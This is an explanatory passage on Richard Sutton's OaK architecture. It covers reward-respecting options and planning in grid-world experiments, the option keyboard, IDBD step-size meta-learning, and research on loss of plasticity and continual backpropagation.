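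Suppose planning has already found the hallway's value of 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. Every cell in the left room still has a value of 0, and the planner now picks the start cell. Each single move leads to a cell worth 0, so no single move has a backed-up value above 0. The hallway option has a predicted reward of 0 and a hallway number of 0.99¹², so its backed-up value is

0 + 0.99¹² × 0.99⁵ = 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.843

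This is the correct value of the start cell, and the planner found it with one look-ahead using the option's model. With single moves only, the value would have to pass back through the 12 cells of the route in order. The planner picked cells at random, so any given cell came up once in 72 updates on average. With the option's model, the planner only has to pick the start cell, which takes about 72 updates, while passing the value back along one particular route with single moves takes about 864.

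Models can also be chained. *Discovering Temporal Structure* explains that the model of one option followed by another has the same form as the model of a single option, so the robot could treat "reach the hall" followed by "go and dock" as one longer option.

The bonus weight shaped the hallway option but does not appear in the planning update, which uses the hallway's ordinary value estimate of 0.951. An option trained with a very high bonus weight might cut through the gray region. It would lose at least 1 before reaching the hallway, and the +1 at the goal comes later and is discounted more, so the option's backed-up value from the start cell would be below zero. The planner would prefer a move that avoids the gray region. As long as the model and the value estimates are accurate, the robot can learn an option that sacrifices a lot of reward and still have no reason to choose it.

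Sutton and colleagues call an option useful if its model gives the highest backed-up value in at least one state. They also assume that models will usually be accurate and stable while values are still changing. Chess fits this assumption well, because a player can know exactly how the pieces move and still be unsure how good most positions are. A house fits it less well, because if the owners move the dock, the robot has to relearn both the option and its model before planning can help.

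The planner in the experiment could also pick from a complete list of the grid's cells, which a robot would not have. In a large world, the agent must decide which situations are worth thinking about, a problem called search control. Search control has its own step in the Alberta Plan, just before STOMP. Sutton and colleagues wrote in 2022 that planning with approximate values, options and chance events was still not well understood.

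### Acting on the plan

Planning changes the agent's estimates, but the agent must still choose an action. Kudashkina and colleagues note that, because planning has to work with state values, it remains an open question how planning should influence that choice. They tested three methods.

When Sutton and colleagues measured how well their plans worked in the grid, the agent looked ahead from each cell with every model and found the action or option with the highest backed-up value. If it was an action, the agent took it. If it was an option, the agent took one move from the option's policy and then chose again in the next cell, so it was never committed to an option for more than one move.

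The 1999 paper justifies dropping an option before it ends. If an agent knows the value of each option when it runs every option to the end, then switching whenever another option looks better will give results at least as good from every state. Sutton and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that crossed an open space from landmark to landmark. It needed 600 steps if it went all the way to each landmark and 474 if it could switch early and cut the corners. The best possible route took 425. Even an agent that reconsiders on every step benefits from having options, because their models help it find good values quickly.

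An option can thus be valuable in planning even if the agent never runs it from start to finish. Slides from a reinforcement-learning course at McGill University (2022) go further and suggest that the options an agent runs could, and perhaps should, differ from those whose models it uses to work out which choices led to reward. For example, an option for exploring needs to take the agent consistently away from where it is, so it may be a poor guide to what a skilled agent could achieve.

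For the cleaning robot, learning about a subproblem, planning with its model and acting on it are therefore separate activities. It might learn a docking option from ordinary cleaning runs that happen to pass the dock, use the model to judge whether it can safely clean one more room, and decide against docking each time. The number of subproblems a robot has set itself is a poor guide to how many it will act on.

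The separation has limits, because off-policy learning needs relevant data. Random moves were enough to find the hallway in a grid of 72 cells, but random wheel turns would rarely take a robot from a back bedroom to its dock, so at some point the robot may have to practice the trip deliberately. The 2022 experiments did not address when an agent should give up reward now to learn a skill it might use later, because the agent moved at random throughout training.

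In these experiments, planning improved only the values of the main task. The agent learned its options entirely from experience, and a subtask affected its choices only through the main-task value of what the option's model predicted. Sutton and colleagues proposed extending planning to the subtasks' own values as future work. The Alberta Plan describes planning more generally, as improving the agent's policies and value functions. Sutton and colleagues also suggested that an agent could build its models by planning, for example by working out the results of a long option from the models of single moves, and thought this might deserve to be called reasoning.

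Planning for subtasks would let the robot work out a better route to the dock without driving it. The bonus weight would also affect planning again, because the robot would be planning to maximize its score on the subtask, including the bonus for stopping at the dock. Whether the robot used the result could still depend on the main task.

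## Do reward-respecting options improve planning in experiments?

Reward-respecting options improved planning in small grid worlds. Sutton and colleagues ran one comparison in the two rooms and another in a larger grid of four rooms. In both, the planner progressed fastest with models of reward-respecting options. They started each plan with every value at zero, tracked the estimated value of the start cell, and measured effort by the number of look-aheads.

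That measure doesn't count the experience the agent needs to learn its options and models. The experiments therefore test whether an option's model is useful once the agent has it, but not whether it is useful enough to justify learning it.

### Two rooms

In the two-room grid, the planner always had models of the four single moves. In one condition it also had a model of the option from the reward-respecting subtask with a bonus weight of 1, and in another it had a model of an option that took the shortest path to the hallway. The third condition used single moves alone. Planning eventually found the best policy and the correct value of the start cell, about 0.843, in all three conditions. Compared with single moves alone, adding the reward-respecting option made planning much faster, while adding the shortest-path option made it slower.

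Sutton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The planner tries every model each time it updates a cell, so adding a fifth model means five look-aheads per update instead of four. An option that never helped would therefore increase the computation needed for planning by 25%. The shortest-path option also crosses the gray penalty region, so it is rarely part of a good route. The researchers did not separate the two effects, but the explanations are compatible, since an option that is seldom part of a good route seldom saves enough computation to offset its extra look-aheads. The reward-respecting option required just as many look-aheads per update and still saved a lot of work.

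This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because both options aim for the same hallway cell. The difference comes from how the two subtasks score the path there.

### How large should the bonus be?

The researchers then trained the hallway option with four different bonus weights, learned a model of each version and planned with it.

| Bonus weight | Learned option | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Avoids the gray region; in the right room, heads more for the goal than the other versions do | Fastest at first, slower later |
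| 1 | Avoids the gray region on the way to the hallway | Much faster than with single moves alone |
| 10 | Falls between the versions for 1 and 100 | Keeps the advantage |
| 100 | Takes the shortest path through the gray region | As slow as with the shortest-path option |

At a weight of 100, each extra step on the way to the hallway lowers the subtask's return about as much as a gray cell does. The subtask is still reward-respecting by definition, because it includes every penalty, but its option is no better for planning than one that ignores the penalties. A reward-respecting option is therefore useful only if the bonus is in proportion to the rewards.

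The version with a weight of 0.1 has the opposite problem. Continuing from the hallway to the goal is worth about 0.95, far more than the 0.1 for stopping, so a perfectly learned option would go through the hallway and finish the main task. Sutton and colleagues think planning started so quickly because this option was already close to the best policy. If so, the agent had done much of the work of planning while learning the option. They do not explain why planning later slowed down.

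The researchers conclude from the result at a weight of 10 that the advantage is robust to the choice of weight. A tenfold range is encouraging, but every reward in this grid is 1, 0 or −1, so a designer can see roughly what size of bonus makes sense. The cleaning robot, whose rewards run from −50 to 1, would have to work out a suitable size from its own past weights. In the two rooms, the agent's past weights would have given about 0.95, close to the 1 the researchers used, but only after the agent had mastered the main task and had little planning left to do.

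### Four rooms

The second comparison added random movement, more options and more competing methods. The agent starts in the upper-left room and must reach a goal in the lower-right room, which again gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Each step in a gray region of the lower-left room gives a reward of -1. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9, so an agent that walks along the edge of the gray region will sometimes slip into it.

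The researchers gave the agent four reward-respecting subtasks, one for each hallway, all with a bonus weight of 1. They compared the resulting options with three other sets:

- four shortest-path options, one for each hallway;
- four eigenoptions, which ignore the main reward;
- options from the option-critic, which uses no subtasks.

They also planned with single moves alone. For each set of options, they learned models and planned with them as before.

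Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by the shortest-path options, the eigenoptions and the option-critic's options. Planning with single moves alone was slower than planning with the eigenoptions at first, but it later overtook them and ended with a slightly higher estimated value than any of the option sets. The options therefore helped the planner reach a good answer quickly, but there is no sign that they improved the final answer.

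The shortest-path options did better here than in the two rooms, probably because most of the reward-respecting options' routes were also shortest paths. The routes differed mainly where a detour avoided the gray region. Counting the reward will change few routes if a world has few penalties along the way. The gap between reward-respecting options and eigenoptions is harder to interpret, because the two sets differ in where they lead as well as in whether they count the reward. Hallways are very good targets in a grid of rooms, and the eigenoptions were not given them.

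The option-critic came last even though it works only from the main reward. Its options consistently reached the goal, and in a representative run one led from the start to a hallway and another from there to the goal. The models of these options were also very accurate. But the planner picked cells at random from the whole grid, including many that the options rarely visited and where they had learned very little. Sutton and colleagues note that a planner with a better way of choosing which states to update might benefit more from the same options. The option-critic's last place is therefore partly a result of how this planner works and doesn't show that the method is worse in general.

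### Estimated and actual values

The slight lead of single moves at the end may not be real, because the researchers plotted the planner's own estimates, which can be too high. Several methods ended with estimates above the highest value any policy could achieve. The likely cause is *maximization bias*, which arises when an agent takes the largest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose two options are each worth 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. At least one of them is too high three times out of four, so the larger estimate averages 0.55. The planner takes such a maximum at every update and uses the result to update other cells, which spreads the error.

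Maximization bias makes the final estimates unreliable, but it does not obviously explain why single moves did best. Adding four options gives the planner more estimates to choose from, which should increase the bias, other things being equal.

To check the estimates, Sutton and colleagues repeated all their planning tests and measured performance directly. After each planning update, the agent made one trip from the start cell, using the policy that its current values implied, and the researchers recorded the discounted reward it earned. They stopped any trip that lasted 1,000 steps and averaged the results over 30 runs. This is called a Monte Carlo estimate because it averages random samples.

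The two measures differed most at the beginning. For the first few hundred updates, the real trips earned negative totals in every condition because the agent kept entering the gray region, while the estimated values in the two rooms were already slightly positive. The Monte Carlo results measure the agent's performance more directly, but they are noisier, and the researchers say this measure makes differences between methods harder to see. The ranking of the methods is therefore based mainly on the estimates.

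### What the grids leave out

The researchers chose the hallways, and this probably matters more than the small size of the grids. In the two rooms, adding one well-chosen option raised the number of look-aheads per update from four to five. If the agent had made an option for each of its 72 features, as OaK's rule of one subtask per feature suggests, every update would have taken 76. Some of those options would have been useful too, but nobody knows whether they would have saved enough work to make up for nineteen times as many look-aheads per update. The experiments show that a good option can speed up planning, but they leave open whether an agent can find enough good options to make up for the poor ones.

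The features were also *one-hot*, with a separate one for each cell, so the agent had to reach one particular cell to attain a feature. The 2022 experiments therefore could not test part of the appeal of feature attainment, which is that one option could serve for many positions, such as all the places in the hall where the cleaning robot has "dock in view".

In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) argue that options aimed at a complete state apply only in narrow regions, so an agent ends up with more options than it can handle. Their method picks a small set of relevant features for each subgoal. The resulting options worked in a wider range of situations and sped up exploration in three image-based environments, including the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. These results support aiming options at features for exploration, but they provide little evidence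 about whether such options would reduce the computation needed for planning.

The steps also ran in sequence, so the planner always had finished options and fixed models. Sutton and colleagues expected that running all the steps at once would be straightforward, though they said new problems would probably come up. *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* found one such problem in a related setting. Its agent added a new eigenoption every 1,000 steps and treated its options as extra actions, learning their values as it went. In most runs it learned faster than an agent that used the options only to explore. In a few runs it did much worse, because it jumped from one option to another and never made enough single moves to find a nearby goal. Wrong estimates can do more harm for options than for single moves, because an option can take the agent across the room instead of just one step.

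Finally, neither grid ever changed, so the experiments did not test whether an option stays useful as the values of states rise and fall.

### Later tests

The closest later studies test parts of the idea and do not repeat the planning comparison. In *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025) found evidence for taking reward into account. They built eigenoptions from both the connections between states and the rewards for moving between them. They used four small grids with a penalty of 1 for an ordinary step and 20 for a step onto a red tile, and the shortest route to the goal crossed red tiles. Agents with the reward-aware options were better at avoiding these tiles and earned more reward while they learned the main task. They also visited slightly fewer states, since detours take time. When every step had the same penalty, the two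 kinds of eigenoption behaved almost identically.

That pattern matches the 2022 results, where counting the reward mattered most when the direct route incurred negative reward. But Tse and colleagues did not use reward-respecting subtasks, and their agents learned from experience rather than planning with option models.

The ranking of hallway options above eigenoptions looks less secure. In *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, eigenoptions led to faster learning than hallway options in nearly all the layouts tested, which included four-room and nine-room grids. These grids had no penalty regions, and the agents again learned without option models. Eigenoptions still gave a faster start when the agents could use only single moves during learning, which removed any help with exploration, but the agents sometimes kept to poor routes for longer. The study cites the 2022 paper as evidence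 that eigenoptions are quite effective for planning, which is a generous reading because they came third among four sets of options in that paper's test and eventually fell behind single moves.

Options that ignore reward can also help in much larger worlds. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, used eigenoptions in ten difficult Atari games and got a median score about two and a half times as high as without options. In several of these games, reward is so rare that a new agent could learn almost nothing from a subtask based on it. Their agent has no option models, however, and they leave planning with discovered options to future work.

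## What does the OaK architecture add?

In the grid experiments, the researchers decided that the agent should learn to reach the hallway, and the agent kept its hallway option until the end. OaK adds the mechanisms an agent would need to make such decisions itself. The agent would choose which features to turn into subtasks, track how useful the resulting options and models are, and replace the ones that don't help. It would also build new features out of old ones, so it would always have new candidates to try.

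### From a progression to a cycle

The Alberta Plan describes these mechanisms in its last steps. At step 10, the agent takes each of its highest-ranked features through the STOMP progression. Step 10 has no procedure for removing anything, so a robot that chose poor features in its first week would keep the resulting options.

In Step 11, which is OaK, the agent now continually assesses every feature, subtask, option and model, and replaces those that are not useful. For example, if an option's model never helps in planning, the agent should eventually delete the model, the option and the subtask, and start again with a feature that has not yet had a subtask. If a feature becomes less useful for learning and planning, it drops in the ranking, and the agent may replace its subtask with one based on a better feature.

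The agent starts ranking its features long before it has any subtasks. At step 2, it combines existing features into new ones, tests them and discards the least promising, because it can store and gather data on only a limited number. At step 8, the results of model learning and planning also start to influence the ranking. Sutton and colleagues warned that this might not work well until the agent had options. The ranking determines which options the agent learns, and those options affect which features are useful.

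The plan gives no formula for usefulness. The agent could count how often each option's model gives the highest backed-up value, but a simple count would undervalue new options and those that are rarely needed but very valuable. A new option will seldom come out highest at first, because its policy is poor and its model inaccurate, so the agent has to wait before judging it. A cleaning robot might dock once a day and pick up crumbs a thousand times, yet it would lose far more by deleting the docking option. The agent could instead measure how much value an option adds each time planning selects it, but it would have to estimate that with the same value function it is trying to improve.

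### The life of one feature

Suppose a thick rug lies in the hall, close to the robot's dock. The robot already has a feature that is 1 when its wheels drag and another that is 1 when it sees the hall lamp. It multiplies the two to get a new feature that is 1 only on the hall rug, without an engineer telling it about rugs.

The new feature starts with a weight of zero in the value estimate. When the battery is low, being on the rug is better than the other features predict because the dock is close, and learning raises the weight to 3. After a recharge, the weight falls to 1. The feature improves the robot's predictions, and its weight rises and falls, which is what Sutton and colleagues look for in the basis of a subtask. The feature moves up the ranking and replaces one that detects a scuff on the kitchen wall.

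The rug now gets a subtask, with the past high of 3 as its bonus weight. The robot uses cleaning runs that happen to cross the hall to learn an option that takes it to the rug, and then a model of that option. The trip from the kitchen takes ten steps. At a discount rate of 0.9, the predicted reward is about −0.65, and the value of the situation at the end is multiplied by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

One evening, when its battery is low, the robot estimates that being on the rug is worth 8 and that carrying on in the kitchen is worth 1.5. Choosing the rug option is worth −0.65 + 0.35 × 8, or about 2.1, so the robot favors it when planning and records that the model was useful. The robot can also build new features from the rug feature, for instance by combining it with a feature for an open kitchen door to represent a clear path from the hall into the kitchen.

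In spring, the owners roll up the rug. The feature is now always 0 and no longer helps the robot predict anything. The option can't attain its feature, and once the robot has updated its model to reflect that, planning stops selecting the option. The robot deletes the subtask, the option and the model, and uses the space for another feature.

Deleting the rug feature itself is a separate decision, because the robot has built the clear-run feature from it. Removing both could destroy something useful, but keeping the rug feature as an input to the clear-run feature takes up memory. Sutton and colleagues do not discuss what should happen to features built from a deleted one. Replacing elements keeps their number within the agent's memory limits, but does not by itself restrict what the subtasks are about.

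### The option keyboard

A robot that can find dirt and find its dock might do better to look for a place where it sees both. Step 11 therefore includes an *option keyboard*, which Sutton and colleagues took from a 2019 paper by Barreto and others. Each key stands for one feature that has a subtask, and the agent refers to an option by a vector with one number per key. If the first key is dirt and the second is the dock, (1, 0) refers to the dirt option, (0, 1) to the dock option, and (1, 1) to a combination of both, like a chord on a piano. The numbers can be fractions, so (1, 0.5) gives the dock half as much weight as the dirt.

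In one of the two proposed designs, the agent learns a separate option for each feature, and a chord is a fixed blend of those options. Suppose the robot has crumbs on its left and the dock on its right. The dirt option turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and the dock option does the reverse. If the blend averages the probabilities, the robot turns each way half the time and makes little progress toward either the crumbs or the dock. A blend should work better when the options agree, for example if both begin by leaving the bedroom.

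In the other design, the vector defines a new subtask. The agent collects its usual reward along the way, and when it stops, it also receives the sum of the feature values, each multiplied by that feature's number in the vector. With the chord (1, 1), stopping where only the dock is in view earns 1, and stopping in a doorway with a view of both dirt and the dock earns 2. The robot can learn to go to the doorway, which it might not learn from either option alone. But it needs experience to learn this, whereas a blend is available as soon as its component options are.

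The description of this second design leaves the estimated main-task value out of the stopping value, although ordinary feature attainment includes it. The description is only a few lines long, so Sutton and colleagues may have omitted the term for brevity. Read literally, the design would give the robot no credit for stopping somewhere that is good in other respects, such as on a clean floor at a safe distance from the stairs.

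The keyboard lets an agent combine keys in many ways. Ten keys that are either on or off allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, or 59,048 if each key can also be half on. With on/off keys, the 72 features of the two-room grid would allow about 4.7 × 10²¹. Only the second design turns these combinations into subproblems, because a blend is a new behavior with no score of its own. The definition also allows negative numbers, which in the second design would reward the agent for stopping where a feature is low.

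No agent could learn or plan with all of these. In both designs, the agent learns models only of the chords it plays, and the model treats the vector as an arbitrary name for an option. Sutton and colleagues do not explain how the agent should decide which chords to play. When replacement moves a key from the rug to another feature, every chord that includes that key also changes meaning, and the agent's models of those chords are immediately wrong.

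### Helping another agent

Step 12 is about *intelligence amplification*, a term from the 1950s and 1960s for using machines to extend someone else's abilities. Sutton and colleagues want to show that one agent can help a second agent, either a person or another machine, make substantially faster and better decisions.

They describe two versions. A computational *exo-cerebellum*, named after a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, would mainly make predictions and construct features. With one, a person steering a heavy floor polisher might hear a tone shortly before the battery ran out and decide what to do. Their preliminary example is an experiment in which one agent turned its predictions into signals for another agent, which made the decisions. An *exo-cortex* would also form policies and make plans for its partner, such as the order in which to polish the rooms.

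The Alberta Plan does not explain how the agent would learn what its partner is trying to achieve, which matters because the agent's main task is still to maximize its own reward. The plan describes its last steps as less concrete than the others and likely to change considerably.

### The 2025 and 2026 talks

In the Alberta Plan, OaK was one of several planned prototypes. By his August 2025 talk at the Reinforcement Learning Conference, Sutton was presenting it as a route to superintelligence.

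The blogger galtay's notes on the August talk, which quote Sutton's slides, list three goals for the design. The agent should be *domain-general*, with nothing in it specific to one world, and *experiential*, learning as it runs. Both goals were already prominent in the Alberta Plan. The agent should also be *open-ended*, able to become as sophisticated as its computing resources allow. This third goal explains why Sutton puts so much weight on constructing features, because an agent with a fixed set of features would eventually run out of new subtasks to try.

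According to the same notes, the agent does eight things in parallel:

1. It learns a policy and a value function for maximizing reward.
2. It generates new features from existing ones.
3. It ranks the features.
4. It creates a subproblem for each highly ranked feature.
5. It learns options that solve the subproblems, along with their value functions.
6. It learns models of its options and actions.
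7. It plans with the models.
8. It keeps records of how useful everything is and decides what to keep.

The fourth item qualifies Sutton's statement at MIT that each feature produces a subproblem. Both the slides and the Alberta Plan restrict subproblems to highly ranked features, so he was probably simplifying. The restriction also limits the computation needed for planning.

The main task is still defined by a single numerical reward. Sutton defended this in August with the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of such a reward. The subproblems are therefore auxiliary to the main task, even though the agent solves each of them separately.

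The abstract Amii published with the recording of the August talk lists three special features of OaK. Every component learns continually, every learned weight has its own step size, and the agent continually creates abstractions through FC-STOMP, which adds feature construction (FC) before the four original stages. The Alberta Plan already included feature construction, but as a separate step well before STOMP, whereas FC-STOMP includes it in the same cycle. MIT CSAIL's abstract for the 2026 lecture lists the same five stages but describes the second as posing a subproblem "to achieve the feature".

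Neither abstract mentions the option keyboard or says that the subproblems should respect the main reward. Both abstracts are only a paragraph or two long, so these omissions are weak evidence that Sutton has changed his mind about either. The role of step sizes has changed more definitely. In 2022, learning a separate step size for each weight was a research topic for step 1, in a simple setting with fixed features. By 2025, it was a defining property of the whole architecture.

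### A step size for every weight

A larger step size lets a weight adapt faster when the world changes, but it also makes the weight more sensitive to random noise and more likely to lose earlier learning. In the earlier example of the robot's value estimate, all three weights had a step size of 0.1, a compromise between adapting quickly and preserving earlier learning.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton described giving each weight its own step size as the first part of a solution to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning something new destroys what a network has already learned. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would hardly affect them, and only the weights that needed to change would change much.

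An engineer could not choose millions of step sizes by hand, so the agent has to learn them as well, a process called *meta-learning*. Sutton published a method for this in 1992 under the name Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta, or IDBD. For each weight wᵢ, the agent also stores βᵢ, which is the logarithm of the step size αᵢ, and hᵢ, a fading record of the weight's recent changes. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, give the updates as follows:

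βᵢ ← βᵢ + θδxᵢhᵢ

αᵢ ← e^βᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢδxᵢ

hᵢ ← (1 − αᵢxᵢ²)⁺hᵢ + αᵢδxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the feature, δ is the correct answer minus the prediction, and θ is the *meta-step size*, which controls how quickly the step sizes change. The ⁺ sign means a negative result counts as zero. Working with the logarithm keeps every step size positive and makes it grow or shrink by a percentage.

Suppose the robot predicts how many crumbs it will pick up in the next minute, using two features. The first equals 1 when someone is sitting at the table, and the second equals 1 when the lamp is on. Both are 1 now, and their weights are 2 and 1, so the robot predicts three crumbs. It picks up five, so δ = 2. The meta-step size is 0.1.

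| | Someone at the table | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| Record of recent changes, h | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Old step size | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Change in β | 0.1 × 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 2 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.1 |
| New step size | 0.111 | 0.090 |
| New weight | 2 + 0.111 × 2 ≈ 2.22 | 1 + 0.090 × 2 ≈ 1.18 |
| New h | 0.67 | −0.27 |

The table weight had recently been rising, and the new error pushes it up again, so it has been changing too slowly. Its step size grows by about 10%. The lamp weight had been falling, but the same error pushes it up, so it is probably responding to noise. Its step size shrinks by about 10%. Twenty changes of this size in β would raise the table weight's step size to about 0.74 and lower the lamp weight's to about 0.014.

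Before the agent learns from a new example, it uses that example to check the effects of its earlier learning. If h and the new correction have the same sign, larger steps in the recent past would have made the current error smaller. In 1992, Sutton compared this to cross-validation, in which researchers test a model on data they held back from training. In the OaK abstracts, the agent learns its step sizes by "online cross-validation", which probably refers to this method.

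Degris and colleagues tested IDBD on a prediction problem with 20 inputs. The correct weight was always zero for 15 of the inputs and either 1 or −1 for the other five. Every 20 examples, one of those five weights changed sign. IDBD learned small step sizes for the constant weights and kept larger ones for the changing weights. It did as well as a method in which the researchers set the step size to zero for the 15 constant weights and to the best common value for the other five.

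RMSProp and Adam, two widely used methods, did slightly worse than one fixed step size for all the weights. Both adjust each weight's step size according to how large its recent corrections have been. In this problem, the corrections were about equally large for all the weights, so their size did not indicate which weights needed to change.

In another test, the learner had to track a single drifting number from noisy observations. If the number typically moves by a tenth of the size of the noise at each time step, the best step size is about 0.095. If it moves by three times the size of the noise, the best step size is about 0.91. IDBD's step size followed the best one as the rate of drift changed. RMSProp reduced its step size when the drift sped up, although it should have increased it, because faster drift caused larger errors and RMSProp takes smaller steps when errors are larger.

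These results show why Sutton wants step sizes that depend on whether a change would have helped, but they don't show that IDBD is ready for OaK. Degris and colleagues found that making the changing weights ten times larger or smaller shifted the best meta-step size by five orders of magnitude, while the best ordinary step size stayed the same. IDBD therefore replaces one number that an expert has to set with another that can be harder to set. The original version also works only for linear predictions. *TIDBD* (2018) extended it to temporal-difference learning, and in July 2026 Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab published a version for neural networks called NetworkIDBD. According to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026), NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in the lab's tests, while ordinary gradient descent also fit the noise.

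The step sizes might also help the agent rank its features. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski suggested that relevant features should have large step sizes and irrelevant ones small, and called this a kind of representation learning. But under IDBD, an important feature whose weight never needs to change should also end up with a small step size. The test with 20 inputs could not reveal this problem, because all its constant weights were zero. A large step size may be a better guide to which features deserve subtasks than to which are important, since a feature whose weight never changes makes a useless subtask. But a weight can keep changing for reasons unrelated to planning, so the agent would still need to check whether the resulting option helped.

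### What Sutton considers unsolved

Sutton told an audience at MIT that OaK needs reliable continual learning, which researchers do not yet have, and that this is the main reason he cannot show large-scale examples. According to The Tech, he said conventional deep learning can fail catastrophically, either by forgetting or through *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new. Step-size optimization mainly addresses forgetting. Sutton wants the agent to grow by generating new features and testing them. His example was continual backpropagation, which keeps adding units with random weights to a network.

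Sutton now also gives continual learning a higher priority. The second of the Alberta Plan's twelve steps was called "supervised feature finding". In the 2026 interview, he called it continual deep learning and said it was almost the most important step because it would unlock everything else.

The Tech reported a second missing part, a way to generate good new features from existing ones. An agent with 1,000 features could form 499,500 pairs, most of them useless. Testing can remove bad candidates, but each test takes experience and memory, so the method that proposes features has to be reasonably selective.

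In August 2025, Sutton sorted the parts of the design by how much progress researchers had made on them. Some seemed done, and others would be done once continual deep learning and meta-learning worked. Others had "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal", and some seemed easy but had to wait for the rest. Better learning algorithms alone would therefore not finish the design.

Even if every part worked, the agent would have to keep its knowledge consistent while replacing pieces of it. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that Oak Lab's biggest ambition was probably to build a mind that covers everything from muscle movements to airline trips and corrects itself instead of drifting into nonsense. In OaK, the corrections come from prediction errors and the agent's records of what has been useful. When the robot replaces a feature, it has to keep cleaning the house while it adjusts every value estimate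 and model that depended on that feature.

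## How much of OaK has been built?

As of December 2026, no published agent appears to run the whole FC-STOMP cycle. Researchers have built versions of most of its parts, but in separate systems where people supplied what the missing parts would have produced. In his 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton still described the architecture as future work: "If everything goes right, we implement the architecture."

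| Part of OaK | What researchers have built | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Constructing features | A network that keeps replacing its least-used units | The replacement rate and the measure of usefulness |
| Posing subtasks | Feature attainment in two small grids | The features to pursue and the bonus weight |
| Learning options and models | Options and models in the same grids; subgoal models for a simulated ball | The subgoals |
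| Planning with the models | Faster planning or learning in both settings | The subgoals, and options and models learned beforehand |
| Removing what doesn't help | A language-model system that prunes its library of helpers | The tasks and a pretrained language model |

*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) presents AgentOWL, which combines several of these parts. AgentOWL learns options and an abstract model of its world together, but someone has to give it a goal. If it has practiced all its options for that goal and none works reliably, it uses a language model to propose a situation from which the goal could be reached, then learns an option that leads from there to the goal. An OaK agent would have to get both the goal and the intermediate situation from its own features.

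### Networks that stop learning

An OaK agent needs a network that can still learn after years of use. Sutton listed the loss of this ability, called loss of plasticity, among his obstacles. It differs from forgetting, because a network can remember its old tasks and still learn new ones badly.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated the problem by training networks on a long series of small image tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The difficulty stayed the same, so a falling score meant that the network was getting worse at learning. Networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly in early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which cannot learn features of its own, and some did worse.

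The researchers also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, using a standard algorithm called PPO. On a floor with constant friction, the robot improved for about 3 million steps and then got much worse. After 20 million steps, it was failing in every episode. The environment had stayed the same, but the data the robot received changed as its behavior changed. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they hardly ever responded to any input.

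Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, trains the network in the usual way but also replaces a few units as it goes. For each unit, it keeps a running average of how much the unit contributes to the next layer:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the w's are its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. From time to time, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest average, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit therefore has no effect until ordinary learning changes its outgoing weights. Its average also starts at zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. Replacement is slow, and in one test the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

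In the image tasks, continual backpropagation did better than every other method the researchers tried. In another test, a network started with five kinds of image and received five more at a time until it had 100. With ordinary training, it ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. Continual backpropagation removed this loss. It also kept the walking robot improving for all 50 million steps, although the researchers combined it there with mild *L2 regularization*, a penalty on large weights, because results otherwise depended too much on the settings.

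Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning requires a random component like this one. Their results only partly support that, because L2 regularization alone, which adds no randomness, kept networks improving over at least 5,000 image tasks. It worked less well for the robot with constant friction, where it made the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behavior.

Continual backpropagation is a basic version of the feature construction that OaK needs, since it generates candidate features and keeps the ones the network uses. But it ranks units by how much they contribute to the network's output, while OaK would also rank features by how much they help with planning. It also tracks each unit's contribution with a running average that halves in about 69 updates if the unit stops responding, so a unit that detects a nearly empty battery could look useless for most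 of the day.

### Later findings on plasticity

J. Fernando Hernandez-Garcia, the second author of the 2024 paper, has since looked for the same problem in language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn. After each round, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned a ninth language, Vietnamese. This training helped the larger models learn Vietnamese at first, but every model eventually became slower at learning it.

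The decline started later in larger models. The training time before it began grew with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.83, so doubling a model's size delayed the decline by about 77%. If the trend continues, a model with 7 billion parameters would start to decline after about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The decline was fairly small, and differences between the languages often hid it. But it also appeared when the researchers mixed all eight languages together, so abrupt changes of task cannot be the only cause. The models already used weight decay, which is closely related to L2 regularization, so a standard penalty on large weights may not be enough to prevent the decline.

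Continual backpropagation did less well in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), where adding it to TD3, a standard learning algorithm, generally did not improve results on simulated robot tasks. The paper suggests that the agents in these tasks mainly needed stability, the ability to keep what they had learned. The researchers mostly reused the 2024 settings, so more tuning might have helped.

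An OaK agent would need both abilities, so Sutton wants to combine continual backpropagation with a learned step size for every weight. He told Sequoia Capital that he hoped to do this in "the next couple years".

### Planning with subgoal models

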